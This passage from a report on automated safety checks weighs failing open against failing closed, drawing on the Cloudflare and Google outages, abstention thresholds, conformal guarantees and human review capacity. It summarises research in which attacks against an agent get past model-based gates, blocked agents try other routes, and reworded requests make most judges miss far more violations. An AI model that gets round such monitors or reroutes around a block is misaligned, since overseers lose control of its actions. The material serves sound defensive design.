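Failing closed makes sense for irreversible actions and for checks that an attacker could disable. However, a broken check that fails closed can block every legitimate email. The total loss is easy to underestimate because *L* is the loss from blocking only one.

A failure in an AI check disrupted a large part of the web on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explained that it uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each website visitor is to be a bot. A change to database permissions more than doubled the number of entries in a file that the model needs. The software had a limit of 200 entries and didn't properly handle larger files, so it crashed. Most traffic recovered after about three hours.

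Different parts of Cloudflare's system failed in different ways:

| Component | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bot score, new software | The error stopped the request | Visitors saw an error page |
| Bot score, old software | Every visitor got a score of zero | Sites with rules against bots turned away real people |
| Access, which checks who may use a company's applications | New logins failed | Nobody got in without a check, but staff were locked out |
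| Email Security | It lost one source of information about senders | Mail still arrived, but spam detection was less accurate |

The old software turned a missing score into zero, as some JavaScript code does. Zero meant "bot" on Cloudflare's scale, but the firm's chain would treat it as "harmless" and send the email.

Under the rule of choosing the less harmful error, failing closed was wrong for the bot score, because a few hours of extra bots do less damage than an unreachable website. It was right for Access, because letting strangers into company applications could do lasting harm. People who had already logged in could keep working, which reduced the disruption.

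The outage also delayed its own repair. Customers couldn't log in to change their settings because login required Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors, which was down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, adds that security systems kept the company's own staff from the tools they needed. A chain that fails closed needs a protected way for operators to get in when the checks are broken.

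Cloudflare (2025) traced the December outage to a similar mistake. Staff had switched off a rule, and code that needed the rule's result returned errors for about 25 minutes because the value was missing. The company announced that it would replace such failures with fail-open handling and would probably give some customers a choice. By May 2026 it had adopted a more careful policy. The system first uses the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, it fails open or closed, whichever Cloudflare's engineers judged better for that component; the bot score, for example, fails open.

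Google had a comparable outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report. A policy update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the service that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised and within their quotas. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, partly because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Google promised to split up the service and make it fail open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where an error lets a customer briefly use too much, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, which Google didn't explicitly exclude.

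Blocking an AI agent can also do harm, because the agent may react by trying something else. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran a small agent on tasks that contained attacks, with and without another model as a gate. The stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a second comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Ray's version of the cost rule therefore compares the benefit of a block with the extra losses it is likely to cause later in the session.

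### How a check can set its own rate of abstention

A designer can also control how many unknowns a check produces. In *selective classification*, a model answers only when it is confident enough. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a check judges 1,000 emails and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it abstains on the 100 it is least sure of, and those include 30 of the mistakes, coverage falls to 90% and selective risk to 2.2%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, those 100 emails include about five mistakes, and selective risk stays at about 5%.

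Chow's rule sets the threshold for abstaining by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of an abstention. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best balance between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. For a safety check, that means requiring different levels of confidence for a pass and a fail.

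Althoubi's *Look Before You Leap* uses a similar curve for agents' commands and edits. *Applicability* is the share of actions that the guard admits and that turn out correct. *Safety* is one minus the share of admitted actions that silently go wrong. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and the designer picks the point with the highest applicability that meets a minimum level of safety.

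When files had changed slightly, a lenient method applied about 98% of edits correctly and put 2.3% in the wrong place without warning. The careful guard made almost no such errors but applied only 51% of edits. Over 1,000 edits, the lenient method would make 23 silent errors, and the careful guard would refuse 490 edits. The careful guard is better if a silent error does more than about 21 times as much harm as a refusal, which seems likely unless good tests run afterwards.

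Althoubi's result for commands is weaker evidence, although it looks even better. Abstaining on one ambiguous kind of option cut false alarms from 10% to 7% without missing any more invalid commands. But none of the benchmark's invalid commands contained an invented option of that kind, so the test couldn't measure how often abstaining would miss such commands.

*Conformal* methods can limit errors without correct probabilities. Suppose a check has scored *n* known violations and sets its threshold so that it misses *k* of them. If a new violation is *exchangeable* with the known ones, meaning that it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance of missing it is at most:

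```
(k + 1) / (n + 1)
```

The formula implies that a check needs at least 19 known violations to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, even if it catches all of them. With fewer, it can meet the guarantee only by blocking everything.

This happened in one of Ray's experiments, which tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. At a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. Ray split the data in half, which left 17 or 18 malicious instructions for setting the threshold, so even a perfect judge would have failed. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

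Limiting the risk over a whole session requires even more data. Dividing a 5% risk limit equally among 20 actions gives each action a limit of 0.25%, which requires at least 399 known violations. Ray notes that calibrating on whole sessions avoids this division.

Exchangeability also fails when attackers adapt. Ray altered the text that judges saw without making the requests less harmful, and 8 of 11 judges then missed a larger share of violations at the same threshold, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The guarantee is an average over many cases and covers violations like those in the sample, but an attacker will look for different ones.

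A check can have a second threshold, calibrated on harmless emails, and abstain on scores between the two thresholds. A weaker check has a wider gap between its thresholds, so someone has to review more cases.

Asking a model directly whether a case needs a closer look is less reliable than these score-based methods. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four models decide whether simple code could settle each condition in a set of rules or whether it needed judgment. The models agreed on obvious cases but often disagreed on financial and AI regulation. On an agent's own operating rules, they tended to make the same mistake of classing conditions that needed judgment as ones that code could settle. GPT-4o did this for 71% of such conditions in the operating rules, compared with 1% in the regulations. Language models supplied most of the reference answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.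 The error is serious because a system that wrongly relies on code will never escalate the case.

Rhodes proposes testing the code instead of relying on the models' agreement. The system writes the proposed check, then changes the facts the check should depend on. It accepts the check only if the result changes accordingly and the agent can't alter those facts itself.

### How many cases people can review

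In the earlier example of five checks, each with a 2% rate of unknowns, 923 of 10,000 emails a week were unresolved. Over a 40-hour week, that is about 23 an hour. If a review takes five minutes, one person can do 12 an hour.

| Reviewers | Reviews per hour | Average wait before a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Keeps growing, by about 11 emails an hour |
| 2 | 24 | About an hour |
| 3 | 36 | About two minutes |

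The waiting times come from a standard formula that assumes random arrivals and varying review times. Two reviewers can just keep up with the average load, but they have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. Adding a third reviewer cuts the wait from an hour to two minutes.

An outage would overwhelm even three reviewers. If one of the five checks is down for three hours, about 720 emails become unresolved. The reviewers get through 108 in that time, which leaves 612. Afterwards they can clear only 13 emails an hour beyond the usual flow, so the backlog lasts more than a working week. The firm should therefore hold these emails and rerun the failed check once it recovers, which would settle most of them without a person. Cases left unresolved by a gap in the policy should go to a reviewer from the start.

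When the queue is full, each review also delays the others, so *R* rises. Once *R* exceeds $19.92 in the firm's example, reviewing is no longer the cheapest choice for any email. Reviewers should start with the emails where a decision saves the most, those that would be expensive both to pass and to block.

Agents make the review workload much larger. If a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day and 2% are unresolved, five-minute reviews take 83 hours a day, a full day's work for more than ten people. Lowering the unresolved rate to 0.5% would cut that to 21 hours. Althoubi concludes that people can't audit every action of a fast agent, and Rhodes makes the same point about checking every condition of every rule.

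Reviewers' attention is also limited. If 1% of the unresolved emails are harmful, the right answer is "send" 99 times out of 100, and a tired reviewer may start to approve everything. The firm can measure this by adding known harmful test emails and counting how many the reviewers catch. Given the firm's costs, missing one in five harmful emails is enough to make review no better than blocking when *q* is 1%.

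Some emails will still be waiting for review when the employee needs an answer. If the queue software releases them after a day, the firm has only delayed failing open. For a claim file, the request should expire as a refusal marked "not reviewed", so that the employee can phone the garage or ask again.
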